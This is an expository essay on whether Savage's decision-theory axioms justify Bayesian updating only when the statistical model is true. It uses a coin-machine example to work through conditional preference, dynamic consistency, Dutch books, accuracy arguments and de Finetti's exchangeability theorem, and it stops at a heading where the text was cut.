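# Do Savage's Axioms Justify Bayesian Updating Only When the Model Is True?

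## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Bayesian updating is a rule for revising probabilities when evidence comes in. Someone who learns E replaces their probability for a proposition A with their earlier probability for A given E. The best-known argument that a rational person has probabilities to revise comes from the American statistician Leonard Savage. In 1954 he laid down a short list of conditions on preferences, known as Savage's axioms, and proved that anyone who satisfies them chooses as if guided by a probability and a utility (a numerical scale for how good outcomes are). The argument extends to the updating rule if we add conditions on how choices at different times should fit together.

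Some statisticians think the argument applies much less widely than its fame suggests. In *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013) write that the phrase "inference for θ" is "meaningless unless the true parametric family f(·;θ) is known". Here θ is a parameter, an unknown number that picks one probability distribution out of a family. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker add that if the true family is known, it follows from Savage's axioms that the Bayesian update is the rational way to proceed. The journal version, published under the same title (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2016), keeps both sentences word for word.

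They make the remark while proposing a rule that updates through a loss function instead of a true model. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, lists the assumptions behind Bayes' rule as statisticians apply it, including that the model matches how the data arose, and judges that they almost never hold in practice. If Bissiri and colleagues are right about Savage, his axioms do not support most applied Bayesian statistics, whether or not one accepts their proposed rule.

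The statistician George Barnard raised this worry in a discussion with Savage, printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962). He objected that the probabilities of hypotheses add up to one only if somebody has listed every hypothesis that might explain the data, and he thought nobody ever could.

### States, acts and consequences

Savage's theory starts from a person who has to choose. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, the second edition of the 1954 book) uses "the world" for the object the person is concerned about. A state is a description of the world that covers every relevant aspect, and the true state is the one that actually holds. An event is a set of states. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and an act assigns a consequence to every state.

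Savage's book uses an omelet as its illustration. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, possibly rotten, lies beside it. There are two states, one in which the sixth egg is good and one in which it is rotten. If the act is to break the egg into the bowl, the consequence is a six-egg omelet in the good state, and no omelet and five wasted eggs in the rotten state. Breaking it into a saucer first leaves a saucer to wash in both states but risks only the sixth egg. Suppose the cook is also unsure whether a single rotten egg would spoil the omelet. Savage treats this uncertainty about an act's consequences as uncertainty about the state. He describes the states more finely, with four states covering each combination of whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet.

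In Savage's vocabulary, "true" describes a state, such as the egg being rotten. None of these definitions mentions a probability distribution. Bissiri and colleagues mean something different by a "true family", and defining it requires some statistical terms.

### A machine and a family of two

Suppose a machine produces heads or tails at the press of a button. An analyst studying it assumes that the presses are independent and that the chance of heads is either 0.3 at every press or 0.7 at every press. She gives each possibility a probability of one half. In reality the presses are independent, but the chance of heads is 0.5.

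The two possibilities make up a parametric family, a set of probability distributions for the data with one distribution for each value of a parameter. Here the parameter θ can be 0.3 or 0.7. Most families used in practice have infinitely many members, such as the bell curves of every centre and width, but two are enough to raise the problem. The prior, π(θ), assigns each value of θ a probability of one half. The likelihood, f(x; θ), is the probability of the data x under the distribution with parameter θ. For a particular sequence of h heads and t tails, it is θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ.

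Bayes' rule combines the prior and the likelihood into the posterior, the probability of each θ after the data:

π(θ | x) = f(x; θ) π(θ) / m(x), where m(x) = Σ f(x; θ) π(θ)

The sum is over all members of the family, or an integral if θ varies continuously. The quantity m(x) is the probability of the data under the prior and the family together. If the first press gives heads, m(x) is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.5, and the posterior probability of θ = 0.7 is 0.7 × 0.5 / 0.5, or 0.7. Here m(x) equals the machine's real chance of heads only by coincidence, because the calculation doesn't use the real chance. Anyone with a family, a prior and some data can calculate a posterior, so the dispute is about what, if anything, makes it right to believe or act on the result.

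Savage's terms apply readily to the machine. One of the worlds listed in the book is the endless sequence of heads and tails from an everlasting coin, and for the machine, a state would likewise be one such sequence. An act could be a bet that pays ten pounds if the eleventh press gives heads and loses ten pounds if it gives tails. The analyst who works with the family also includes the value of θ in her descriptions.

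### When a family is true

The data-generating process is the distribution from which the data actually come. For the machine, it is independent presses with a chance of 0.5. Jewson defines a model as correctly specified if some value of the parameter gives exactly the data-generating process, and as misspecified otherwise. The analyst's family is misspecified because it contains only θ = 0.3 and θ = 0.7. Adding a third member with θ = 0.5 would make it correctly specified, even if she gave that member a prior probability of one in a million, because correct specification depends only on the family and the machine, not on the prior or anyone's opinion.

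A false family can still be more or less far from the truth, and the usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Write g for the data-generating process and f for a member of the family. The divergence is

KL(g, f) = Σ g(x) log( g(x) / f(x) )

with the sum over all possible data and, again, an integral in the continuous case. In words, it is the average loss in log probability from using f when the data come from g. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions agree. It also changes, in general, if g and f swap places, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For one press of the machine, the divergence of θ = 0.3 from the truth is 0.5 log(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.7), about 0.087 with natural logarithms. By symmetry θ = 0.7 gives the same figure. The member with the smallest divergence is the closest model, and in this example two members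 tie for the title. Had the real chance been 0.6, θ = 0.7 alone would have been closest.

The terms "M-closed" and "M-open", from the textbook by José Bernardo and Adrian Smith, describe the analyst's attitude to a family of models. *Model selection as point estimation* (Gutiérrez-Peña, 2022) summarizes their scheme. On the M-closed view, the analyst believes that one of the candidate models is true. On the M-open view, the candidates are simply a range of models available for comparison, and the analyst has no fuller model that expresses what she does believe, perhaps for lack of time or competence. In an intermediate case, M-completed, she has such a model and judges the simpler candidates by it. Bissiri and colleagues use "M-open" more loosely, for any case in which the analyst knows that no member of the family produced the data.

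Definitions of the M-closed case differ on the point that matters most here. For instance, *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators*, a 2024 paper on combining predictions from several models, describes it as the case in which a candidate "is believed to cover" the data-generating mechanism.

By contrast, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, define M-closed as the case in which the true model is on the list, though researchers do not know which one it is. In the machine example, an analyst who believes that the chance is 0.3 or 0.7 is in an M-closed situation under the definition based on belief, but not under the one based on fact. It is clearer to use "M-closed" and "M-open" for what the analyst believes, and "correctly specified" and "misspecified" for whether the list actually contains the true model.

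### Three readings of "only when"

The claim does not contain the word "only". Its statement that the axioms support updating when the family is known covers one favourable case and leaves every other case open. The restriction to that case comes from the remark about meaninglessness. Bissiri and colleagues give the reason that if no value of θ yields the distribution of the data, the family provides no connection between the data and θ. On this view, a probability of 0.7 for "θ = 0.7" in the machine example is not the probability of anything in particular, because the machine has neither of the two chances.

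Calling a family "known" implies both that it is true and that the analyst believes it is true. Bissiri and colleagues first describe the M-closed case as one in which the analyst "believes that they know" the complete family, and shortly afterwards as one in which the analyst knows it. Jewson similarly asks that the likelihood match how the data arose or, at least, how the user believes they arose. Truth and belief are different conditions, and a further condition, about results, often appears alongside them.

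On the **truth reading**, Savage's axioms justify updating within a family of models only if the family contains the data-generating process. Suppose two analysts have the same prior, preferences and run of ten results. One has a machine whose chance of heads is 0.7, which is in the family, and the other has a machine whose chance is 0.5, which is not. The axioms then justify only the first analyst's update, although neither analyst can tell which machine she has.

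Testing this requires checking the derivation for a premise that fails when the family is false. A simulation cannot settle the question, because it is about what the axioms logically imply. Finding the assumption elsewhere in the literature is not enough either, since an assumption that is customary in the field may not be one that Savage needed. According to *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020), decision theorists who assume that the correct model is among those under consideration often do so following Abraham Wald, whose theory of statistical decisions appeared in 1950.

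On the **belief reading**, the condition is that the agent believes the family contains the data-generating process, whether or not it does. This is a strong belief, because an agent who gives probability one half to each of the family's two members gives none to a chance of 0.5, or to a machine whose presses influence one another. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian*, treat both the prior and the likelihood as beliefs, the first about the parameter and the second about what one would observe given the parameter. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, conclude that on a strict Bayesian position there is no problem of robustness to a wrong model, since the model states what the person believes. (Chris Holmes also co-wrote the claim.) They add that real analysts cannot specify their beliefs so precisely.

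This reading depends on whether the probabilities the analyst wrote down represent her preferences. Savage wanted choices between acts, rather than introspection, to reveal preferences, and the same test works here. Suppose the analyst is offered a bet that pays if between 45 and 55 per cent of the next 10,000 presses give heads. Her family and prior make that all but impossible. If she would nevertheless pay a considerable sum for the bet, the family is a working model that she calculates with but does not believe. One would then have to ask whether axioms about her preferences have any bearing on probabilities that do not represent them.

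On the **success reading**, the claim is that updating is sure to give good results only if the family is correctly specified. Assessing this requires a standard of success, and there are several. Jewson reports that under a correctly specified model, given some technical conditions, the posterior settles around the parameter value that generated the data, and its intervals come to have the error rates that a non-Bayesian statistician would require. Under a misspecified model and similar conditions, the posterior settles around the closest model, and its intervals generally lose that property. How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. Watson and Holmes give the example of fitting a bell curve to data from an exponential distribution, which is lopsided. With a large sample, the estimate of the mean may suffer little, but the estimated probability of landing in a given interval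 may be badly wrong.

Theorems and simulations are the right evidence for claims of this kind. Both must assume a data-generating process and then follow how the posterior behaves. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* notes that even an analyst who has no idea what the process is must conceive of one to argue about what happens as the data accumulate. Such results need no premise about anyone's preferences.

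An analyst can also meet one condition without meeting the other. If she sincerely believes that the chance is 0.3 or 0.7, and faces the machine as described, she meets the condition about belief but not the one about truth. If the real chance is 0.7 and she uses the family only because it is easy to compute with, she meets only the condition about truth. A proof that makes no reference to the data-generating process would count against the truth reading, but it would not establish anything about her winnings. A simulation in which she loses heavily would bear on the success reading, but it could not show which of Savage's axioms, if any, she had violated or misapplied.

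## How Savage's axioms lead to Bayes' rule

Savage's axioms concern a person's preferences between acts. The notation f ≽ g means that the person likes act f at least as much as act g. A constant act has the same consequence in every state. An event is null if changing an act's consequences there never affects her preferences.

### The seven axioms

- P1. She can compare any two acts, and her preferences are transitive: if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h.
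- P2, the sure-thing principle. If two acts pay the same outside an event E, her preference between them does not depend on what that shared payment is.
- P3. If she prefers one consequence to another, she also prefers to get it on any event that is not null, with everything else held fixed.
- P4. Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
- P5. She is not indifferent between all acts.
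- P6. If she strictly prefers f to g, she can divide the states into finitely many events, each so small that changing f or g to some fixed consequence on any one of them leaves her preference as it was.
- P7. If she likes f at least as much as every consequence that g might give, taken for certain, then f ≽ g. The same holds with the preferences reversed, and also for preferences given an event, a notion defined below.

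The derivation of Bayes' rule relies mainly on P2. As an example, suppose there are four tickets that pay prizes in pounds depending on the results of the first two presses of the machine.

| Ticket | Two heads | Head, then tail | Tail first |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| g | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| f′ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| g′ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the first press gives tails, f and g both pay nothing, while f′ and g′ both pay a pound. Under P2, anyone who prefers f to g also prefers f′ to g′, because the only change is to a payment the two tickets share.

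Savage gave the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying some property before a presidential election. The man decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Republican would win, so he buys. Savage called this reasoning the sure-thing principle, though most later writers use that name for P2. He did not want the businessman's reasoning as an axiom because it would bring in "undefined technical terms referring to knowledge and possibility" (quoted in Baccelli and Hartmann 2023, *The Sure-Thing Principle*). P2 replaces "if he knew that E" with a comparison between acts that agree outside E, so the formal theory does not refer to knowledge or learning.

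Baccelli and Hartmann show that the replacement loses little. Given P1, P2 is equivalent to reasoning by cases: if, for each case, f is at least as good as g when the two are made to agree outside that case, then f is at least as good as g overall. Savage had already proved that P2 implies this. With two cases, E and not-E, the proof has two steps. Replacing f's outcomes on E with g's is no improvement, by the assumption and P2. Replacing the outcomes outside E as well is no improvement either, and the result is g, so f ≽ g by transitivity.

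Reasoning by cases can fail if the act influences which case comes about. If buying the property made a Republican victory more likely, the businessman could prefer buying in each case and still do worse by buying. Savage's states are therefore things the person's choice does not affect. This assumption is plausible for the machine, since betting on a press doesn't change its outcome.

P3 and P4 ensure that a consequence has the same value in every state. Without them, we can't infer a person's probabilities from her bets alone. If ten pounds would be twice as useful to someone if the next press gave heads, she would bet as though she thought heads more likely than she does. Savage's remedy is to describe consequences more fully, so that "ten pounds when I need it badly" and "ten pounds when I don't" count as different consequences. Baccelli and Hartmann note that whether rationality requires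 P3 is debatable.

P6 is a different kind of condition because it requires the world to be divisible into very small events. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability* objects that this cannot be a rule of rational conduct, since it makes no sense to tell the world how it ought to be, and concludes that the theorem cannot justify Bayesian reasoning as a norm. That conclusion seems too strong. Savage defended P6 by arguing that a person can always imagine tossing a coin many times, and that the resulting sequences of heads and tails divide the states as finely as she likes. Repeated presses of the machine work equally well. Under the analyst's family and prior, no sequence of 20 presses has a probability above about 0.0004, and more presses divide the states even more finely.

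### From preferences to numbers

By Savage's theorem, a person whose preferences satisfy the seven axioms has exactly one probability P over events, together with a utility u over consequences, such that

f ≽ g exactly when ∫ u(f(s)) dP(s) ≥ ∫ u(g(s)) dP(s)

Each side is an expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of what the act gives in each state s, weighted by the probabilities. The utility is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit, like a temperature scale. P1 to P6 are enough for acts with finitely many possible consequences, and P7 extends the result to the rest.

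The theorem does not restrict which probability the person has. Someone convinced that the machine gives heads nine times in ten can satisfy all seven axioms, and so can someone convinced that it gives tails nine times in ten.

Bets connect P to behaviour. If the person would rather bet on A than on B for the same prize, she regards A as more probable than B. The lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe P4 as the axiom that gives such comparisons a meaning, since without it her answer could change with the prize. To turn comparisons into numbers, Savage uses P6 to divide the states into many events that she regards as almost equally probable. She might, for example, regard a thousand such events as exactly equally probable. If she would rather bet on A than on any 289 of them together, but would rather bet on any 291 of them than on A, then P(A) lies between 0.289 and 0.291.

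Another set of notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explains a shorter method that works if lotteries with known chances are available. She is offered a choice between a prize if A occurs and a lottery ticket that gives the same prize with a stated chance, and the chance is adjusted until she is indifferent. That chance is her probability for A, provided it is the same for every prize.

The analyst gives probability one half to each of her two chances of heads, so her probability for two heads is 0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.7², or 0.29. For a head followed by a tail it is 0.21, and for a head on the first press it is 0.5. If these numbers represent her preferences, and utility is proportional to money for small stakes, then ticket f is worth 29 pence to her and ticket g 21 pence. Tickets f′ and g′ are worth 79 and 71 pence. The shared prize adds 50 pence to the value of each, so the order stays the same,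 as P2 requires.

### Preference given an event

Savage defines a person's preference *given* E using only her present preferences. The act fEh yields what f yields if E occurs and what h yields otherwise. She prefers f to g given E if she prefers fEh to gEh, two acts that agree outside E.

The definition would be useless if her preference changed with the choice of h, but P2 rules this out. In the table, if the first press doesn't give heads, f and g both pay nothing and f′ and g′ both pay one pound. Her preference between f′ and g′ is the same as between f and g, so either pair can define what she prefers given a head.

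Bayes' formula now follows in a few lines. The expected utilities of the two adjusted acts are

fEh: ∫ over E of u(f) dP + ∫ outside E of u(h) dP

gEh: ∫ over E of u(g) dP + ∫ outside E of u(h) dP

The last terms are identical, so they cancel. The person therefore prefers f to g given E exactly when the integral of u(f) over E is larger than the integral of u(g) over E. The weights in these integrals add up to P(E), which is less than one unless she is certain of E. Dividing both sides by P(E) turns them into a proper probability without changing which side is larger. Under the new weights, the probability of any event A is

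P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E)

This is the only probability that represents her preferences given E, by the uniqueness part of Savage's theorem.

The same result follows from a bet that is called off if the first press gives tails. A ticket pays a pound if both presses give heads and nothing if the first gives heads and the second gives tails. If the first press gives tails, the seller refunds the price. At a price of p pounds, the buyer expects to receive 0.29 pounds and to pay 0.5p, because she pays only if the first press gives heads. She is indifferent to buying the ticket when p = 0.29/0.5 = 0.58, which is her probability of a second head given a first.

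The division is defined only when P(E) is greater than zero. If E is null, the person is indifferent between fEh and gEh for all f and g, so her preferences given E contain no information.

### From supposing to learning

The analyst has a conditional probability of 0.58 before she presses the button. Suppose she presses it, sees a head, and now values a ticket on a second head at 90 pence. Her preferences before the press satisfied all seven axioms, and her new preferences may satisfy them too, because a different probability can represent them. Savage's axioms apply to preferences at a single moment, so they can hold at every moment even if her preferences at different moments are unrelated.

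The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out this gap in 1967. He observed that Bayesians treat the probability of A given E as the probability one will have for A after learning E, but the usual arguments don't show that the two are equal. He called the missing premise the dynamic assumption. Economists who credit Savage with the foundation of Bayes' rule, as Wang (2003) does in *Conditional preferences and updating*, take some form of this assumption for granted.

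Decision theorists usually connect a person's earlier and later preferences with two assumptions, dynamic consistency and consequentialism. Galanis (2021) defines dynamic consistency as the requirement that a plan is optimal by the person's later preferences if and only if it was optimal by her earlier ones. Consequentialism requires that her later preferences do not depend on past actions, on payoffs she has forgone or on events that did not occur.

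Suppose a ticket costs 55 pence and pays a pound if the second press gives heads. It will go on sale only if the first press gives heads. Before the first press, the analyst considers a plan to buy the ticket if it goes on sale. The plan gains 45 pence after two heads, loses 55 pence after heads and then tails, and otherwise changes nothing. Its expected value is 0.29 × £0.45 − 0.21 × £0.55, or £0.015. Never buying is worth zero, so she adopts the plan.

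The first press gives heads. If the analyst conditions, she values the ticket at 58 pence and buys it as planned. If she keeps her probability of a second head at 0.5, as it was before the first press, she values the ticket at 50 pence and abandons the plan, even though she had judged that buying would be best if the first press gave heads.

The machine gives heads half the time regardless of earlier results, so the analyst who stays at 0.5 is correct and avoids an overpriced ticket. She is still dynamically inconsistent, because dynamic consistency depends only on whether her later preferences match her earlier ones. She could have held 0.5 consistently by giving two heads a probability of 0.25 from the start. The plan would then have had an expected value of minus 0.025 pounds, and she would not have adopted it.

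### Why the two conditions single out Bayes' rule

In *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, Ghirardato (2002) derived expected utility and Bayesian updating together from conditions on preferences before and after information arrives. He also proved relations that others had used without proving them in a fully subjective setting.

The central step is easy to reconstruct. Write ≽ₑ for the person's preferences after she learns E. In the form needed here, the conditions are:

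- Dynamic consistency: if f and g pay the same outside E, then f ≽ₑ g exactly when f ≽ g.
- Consequentialism: if two acts pay the same on E, she is indifferent between them after learning E.

For any acts f, g and h, consequentialism makes her indifferent between f and fEh, and between g and gEh, after she learns E. So f ≽ₑ g exactly when fEh ≽ₑ gEh. Since fEh and gEh both equal h outside E, dynamic consistency requires her to rank them the same way before and after learning E. Therefore f ≽ₑ g exactly when fEh ≽ gEh, which is Savage's definition of preference given E. Her preferences after learning E are the conditional preferences she already had, and the probability that represents them is P(A and E)/P(E).

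The argument also yields P2. Whether f ≽ₑ g does not depend on h, so the ranking of fEh and gEh cannot depend on h either. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) illustrates this with a draw from an urn of amber, blue and green balls. If the ball is not green, the person can bet on amber or blue. If it is green, she receives a fixed payment x. If her later choice between amber and blue matches her earlier plan and does not vary with x, then her earlier ranking of the plans did not vary with x either, as P2 requires.

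Siniscalchi states the full equivalence as a proposition. Given consequentialism, and leaving null events aside, a person with complete and transitive preferences at every stage is dynamically consistent if and only if her initial preferences satisfy P2 and her later preferences come from the initial ones by Bayesian updating. He calls this a "folk theorem", and versions of it go back to Savage's book. So a critic of Bayes' rule can't keep P2, consequentialism and dynamic consistency and still update in some other way.

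Dynamic consistency should apply only to acts that agree outside E. To illustrate why, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, give the example of a person with a fixed budget to spread over bets on various events. Once she learns E, she wishes she had bet the whole budget on E. This does not make her inconsistent, because betting only on E would have left her with nothing if E had not occurred.

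Hanany and Klibanoff also show that a weaker requirement is enough if the person maximizes expected utility both before and after learning. After she learns E, the plan she chose need only be at least as good as any available plan that agrees with it outside E. They also assume that her updated preferences don't depend on which plans were available, that her utility stays the same, and that she assigns zero probability to states outside E. Bayes' rule is then the only way of updating that meets these conditions.

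Hill (2020) argues that the standard formulation misstates dynamic consistency, and that under a better one, people who violate expected utility can also be consistent over time. If so, dynamic consistency alone does not require anyone to accept P2. The objection matters less for someone who accepts P2 for other reasons, because P2 already gives her conditional preferences and she needs only a reason to keep to them when she learns new information.

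### Keeping the rule without P2

Consequentialism is the more disputed of the two conditions. The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that if a person's preferences are not separable across events, the risks she bore on events that did not occur may still properly matter to her. Suppose she had planned on the act g and now learns E. On this view, she should compare two options, f and h, by imagining each on E with g still in place outside E. She then prefers f to h exactly when she originally preferred fEg to hEg, and this preference may vary with g.

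Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, use this as their form of dynamic consistency. They drop P2, keep Savage's other axioms, and apply them to preferences both before and after learning. As Hanany and Klibanoff describe the result, the person must then be probabilistically sophisticated, meaning that she has a single probability over events and judges an act only by the probability it gives each consequence. In Wang's summary, her updating must be Bayesian.

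She need not maximize expected utility. In Siniscalchi's example, a ball is drawn from an urn of a hundred numbered balls. The person gives each ball a probability of one in a hundred and updates by Bayes' rule, but she weighs good and bad outcomes in a way that violates P2. The result still relies on controversial assumptions, because it excludes people whose attitudes to unknown odds don't fit any single probability assignment, as in Daniel Ellsberg's urn experiments. But it weakens the objection that the case for conditioning is only as strong as the case for P2.

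### Sure losses

An older argument for conditioning uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. David Lewis devised the argument, and Paul Teller published it in 1973, crediting Lewis. It applies to the analyst who plans to stay at 0.5 after a head. She regards a bet as fair if its expected value to her is zero, and a bookmaker offers her three fair bets.

Before the first press, she buys the called-off ticket on a second head for 58 pence and bets 4 pence at even odds that the first press will give heads. If it does, the bookmaker buys the ticket back for 50 pence, which is what it is then worth to her.

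If the first press gives tails, she gets the ticket price back and loses 4 pence on the side bet. If it gives heads, she gains 4 pence on the side bet and loses 8 pence on the ticket. Either way she loses 4 pence overall. Someone who conditions avoids this sure loss. Under her initial probabilities, every trade she makes, including the later ones she foresees, has an expected value of zero or more. The same is true of the trades combined, so they cannot lose money in every case.

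The bookmaker needs no information about the machine, because the scheme uses only the analyst's own prices and her plan for changing them. She loses the same 4 pence whether the real chance of heads is 0.5, 0.7 or anything else.

Fahiem Bacchus, Henry Kyburg and Mariam Thalos criticized the argument in *Against Conditionalization* (1990). They argued that avoiding a sure loss takes only deductive logic, because a person who can see that a set of bets must lose can refuse it, whatever her probabilities are. Since she can avoid the loss so easily, they thought, her vulnerability to it does not show that her way of updating her probabilities is irrational.

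Defenders reply that the loss is only a symptom of inconsistent valuations. The analyst values the same ticket at 58 pence if she buys it conditionally today, but at 50 pence if she trades it tomorrow once the condition has been met. Refusing to trade does not remove the inconsistency. Suppose the first press gives heads, and she then sees the trap and keeps her ticket. She has gained 4 pence on the side bet, but she holds a ticket that cost her 58 pence and that she now values at 50. By her new valuation she is 4 pence worse off overall, as she would also have been after tails.

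That reply works if she has a settled plan, because she then holds both valuations at the same time, but it is much weaker if she has none. A bookmaker cannot arrange the side bet without knowing which way her price will move, and a person with no plan who changes her mind has not contradicted anything she thought beforehand. The Dutch book is a good argument against planning to update in any way other than by Bayes' rule. It applies to people who make no plans, or who break them, only if we add a premise about consistency over time, which dynamic consistency provides.

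Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, considers a decision-maker who violates Bayes' rule by adopting a new model after her initial one fails a statistical test. In his setting, dynamic consistency is equivalent to the absence of Dutch books, and someone who is almost always Bayesian is vulnerable only to small Dutch books. A statistician who occasionally replaces a model when the data look wrong therefore does not risk large losses to a bookmaker. She is still inconsistent in the strict sense, and the theorem does not settle how much a small inconsistency should worry her.

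### Expected accuracy

In 2006, Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proposed an argument based on accuracy rather than money. They suppose that a person wants her probabilities to be accurate and knows which pieces of evidence she might receive. Before receiving any, she chooses a plan for which probabilities to adopt in response to each piece. They prove that conditioning is the plan with the highest expected accuracy.

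The proof depends on how one scores accuracy. One standard method gives a penalty equal to the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. If the analyst adopts the probability q for a second head after seeing a first, the penalty she expects is

0.58(1 − q)² + 0.42q²

The expected penalty is lowest at q = 0.58, where it is 0.2436, compared with 0.25 at q = 0.5. The squared penalty is a strictly proper score, meaning that whatever probability you hold, you expect it to score better than any other. Greaves and Wallace's result holds for all strictly proper scores.

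Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos object that the analyst can turn down the bets, but that objection doesn't apply here because no one is betting. The argument is still about plans, though. Suppose she has seen a head and has drifted to 0.5. If she now uses the same score and her new probabilities to work out which probability will be most accurate, the answer is 0.5. This is because, under a strictly proper score, any set of probabilities has the best expected score when the expectation is calculated from those same probabilities. Her reason for going back to 0.58 has to come from the authority of her earlier opinion, which the theorem assumes.

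The argument also uses the analyst's own expectation. The figures 0.58 and 0.42 come from her probabilities, and nobody has checked them against the machine.

### What the derivation assumes

If the truth reading is right, at least one of the premises below must fail whenever the family is false.

| Premise | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| P1 and P2 | Preferences between acts at one time |
| P3 and P4 | How she values consequences and prizes on different events |
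| P5, P6 and P7 | Whether she cares about anything, how finely she can divide the states, and acts with infinitely many consequences |
| Acts do not influence states | The relation between her choices and what happens |
| E is not null | Her attitude to the evidence before she has it |
| E is true and is all that she learns | The evidence |
| P1 holds after she learns E | Her later preferences |
| A plan is worth what the matching act is worth | How she values plans |
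| Dynamic consistency | The fit between earlier and later preferences |
| Consequentialism | What may affect her later preferences |
| She trades at her own fair prices and has a settled updating plan (Dutch book only) | Her betting |
| She wants accuracy, by a strictly proper score, and can list the possible evidence (accuracy argument only) | Her aims and her evidence |

Epstein and Le Breton drop P2 and consequentialism, and instead apply Savage's remaining axioms to the agent's later preferences. The premise about plans excludes people who care when they learn something as well as what they eventually receive. Siniscalchi does not need this premise. Ghirardato does not have to assume stable tastes separately, because they follow from P3 and the two conditions on later preferences.

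None of these premises mentions the data-generating process. The word "true" appears in one row, where it applies to the evidence. If the analyst misreads a tail on the display as a head, she conditions on something false. In practice, it is just as important that E is all she learns. Suppose a colleague presses the button twice out of her sight and says that one of the results was a head. How she should update depends on whether the colleague would have mentioned a tail, because the remark itself is part of her evidence.

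The requirement that E is not null comes closest to a condition on the model. If the analyst had considered only two possibilities, a machine that always gives heads and one that always gives tails, a head followed by a tail would have had probability zero, and the derivation would not have determined how she should update. So the derivation can fail to apply when the family is false. The family with chances of 0.3 and 0.7 is also false, but the derivation applies after any finite record of heads and tails, because the family gives every such record a positive probability.

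The calculations used only three of the analyst's probabilities: 0.5 for a head on the first press, 0.29 for two heads, and 0.21 for a head and then a tail. She got these by averaging over her two values of θ, but the arguments did not depend on that. Someone who had never heard of parametric families, but who assigned the same three probabilities because they felt that heads tend to follow heads, would have the same reasons to move to 0.58.

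## Where the parametric family enters the argument

Savage's theorem gives the analyst a probability over states. If each state is an endless sequence of heads and tails, that probability covers events such as two heads in the first two presses, or fewer than 500 heads in the first thousand. It doesn't cover "θ = 0.7", because no state includes θ. The analyst could include θ in her descriptions of the states, as she did when she set up the problem. But then some of her acts would be bets that nobody could settle, since the machine displays its results but not its chance of heads. *Classical Subjective Expected Utility* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2012) excludes bets on models from its theory because nobody can observe a model.

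The family therefore has to come from outside the seven axioms. It can come from a further pattern in her opinions about the sequence, or she can take it as already known.

### When the order of results does not matter

Suppose the analyst thinks that the order of the presses carries no information. She then gives the same probability to any two sequences of the same length with the same number of heads. Statisticians call such probabilities exchangeable. In terms of preferences, she is indifferent between a prize for a head followed by a tail and the same prize for a tail followed by a head. This is a strong condition, and none of Savage's axioms requires it. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, calculates that she needs 2ᴺ − 1 separate numbers to specify her probabilities for N presses without exchangeability, but only N with it. For ten presses,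 the count falls from 1,023 to 10.

In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that exchangeability brings coin-like models with it. If her probability for the endless sequence is exchangeable, there is exactly one distribution π over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that any particular sequence of h heads and t tails has the probability

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ dπ(θ)

The right-hand side contains a likelihood and a prior, though she began with neither. She bets as if someone had drawn a chance of heads from π and then built a machine that lands heads with that chance on each press, independently of the others. Conversely, every such mixture is exchangeable. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (2024) credits the most general form of the theorem to Edwin Hewitt and Savage himself.

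The parameter need not have been drawn from π. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, give the example of an urn with a fixed but unknown mix of two colours. No one picked the mix at random, but a person who thinks the order of the draws is uninformative will bet as if someone had. They treat exchangeability as an expression of the agent's information, not as a physical property of the draws, and warn that the usual shorthand for the theorem can misleadingly suggest that a true distribution exists. The dependence between presses also reflects the agent's information. The analyst raises her probability of a head from 0.5 to 0.58 after seeing one because she learns something about the next press from the last, even if no press affects another.

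De Finetti's theorem also gives θ a place in the states. With two outcomes, the prior encodes beliefs about the limiting frequency, as *The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains. (The limit exists only if her probabilities add up over infinitely many separate events, which is slightly more than Savage's axioms guarantee.) A bet on "θ = 0.7" is then a bet that the proportion of heads settles at 0.7, which is a fact about the sequence. In *Parametric Representation of Preferences*, Al-Najjar and De Castro (2010) build their whole theory this way, starting from preferences that stay the same when the presses are relabelled, deriving the parameters from that symmetry, and treating bets on parameters as ordinary acts.

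Exchangeability doesn't determine where the weight of π lies. It could be spread evenly over every chance from 0 to 1. The analyst's family adds the opinion that all of the weight is on 0.3 and 0.7. Fortini and Petrone describe parametric models in general as the result of further information that restricts the prior. The restriction has to rule out more when the data are measurements instead of heads and tails, because exchangeability alone then gives a mixture over every possible distribution. To narrow the mixture to bell curves, a person needs another judgement of symmetry. Roughly, she must regard any two samples as equally probable if they have the same mean and the same spread around it.

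On this account the family is part of a description of someone's beliefs. Poirier concludes that one should not call such restrictions true or false, since they restrict beliefs about reality and aren't properties of it. That is fair for the weights of one half but less convincing for the family itself. Someone whose prior puts all its weight on 0.3 and 0.7 is certain that the long-run frequency will be one of the two, and she will be wrong because the machine's chance is 0.5.

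### Taking the family as known

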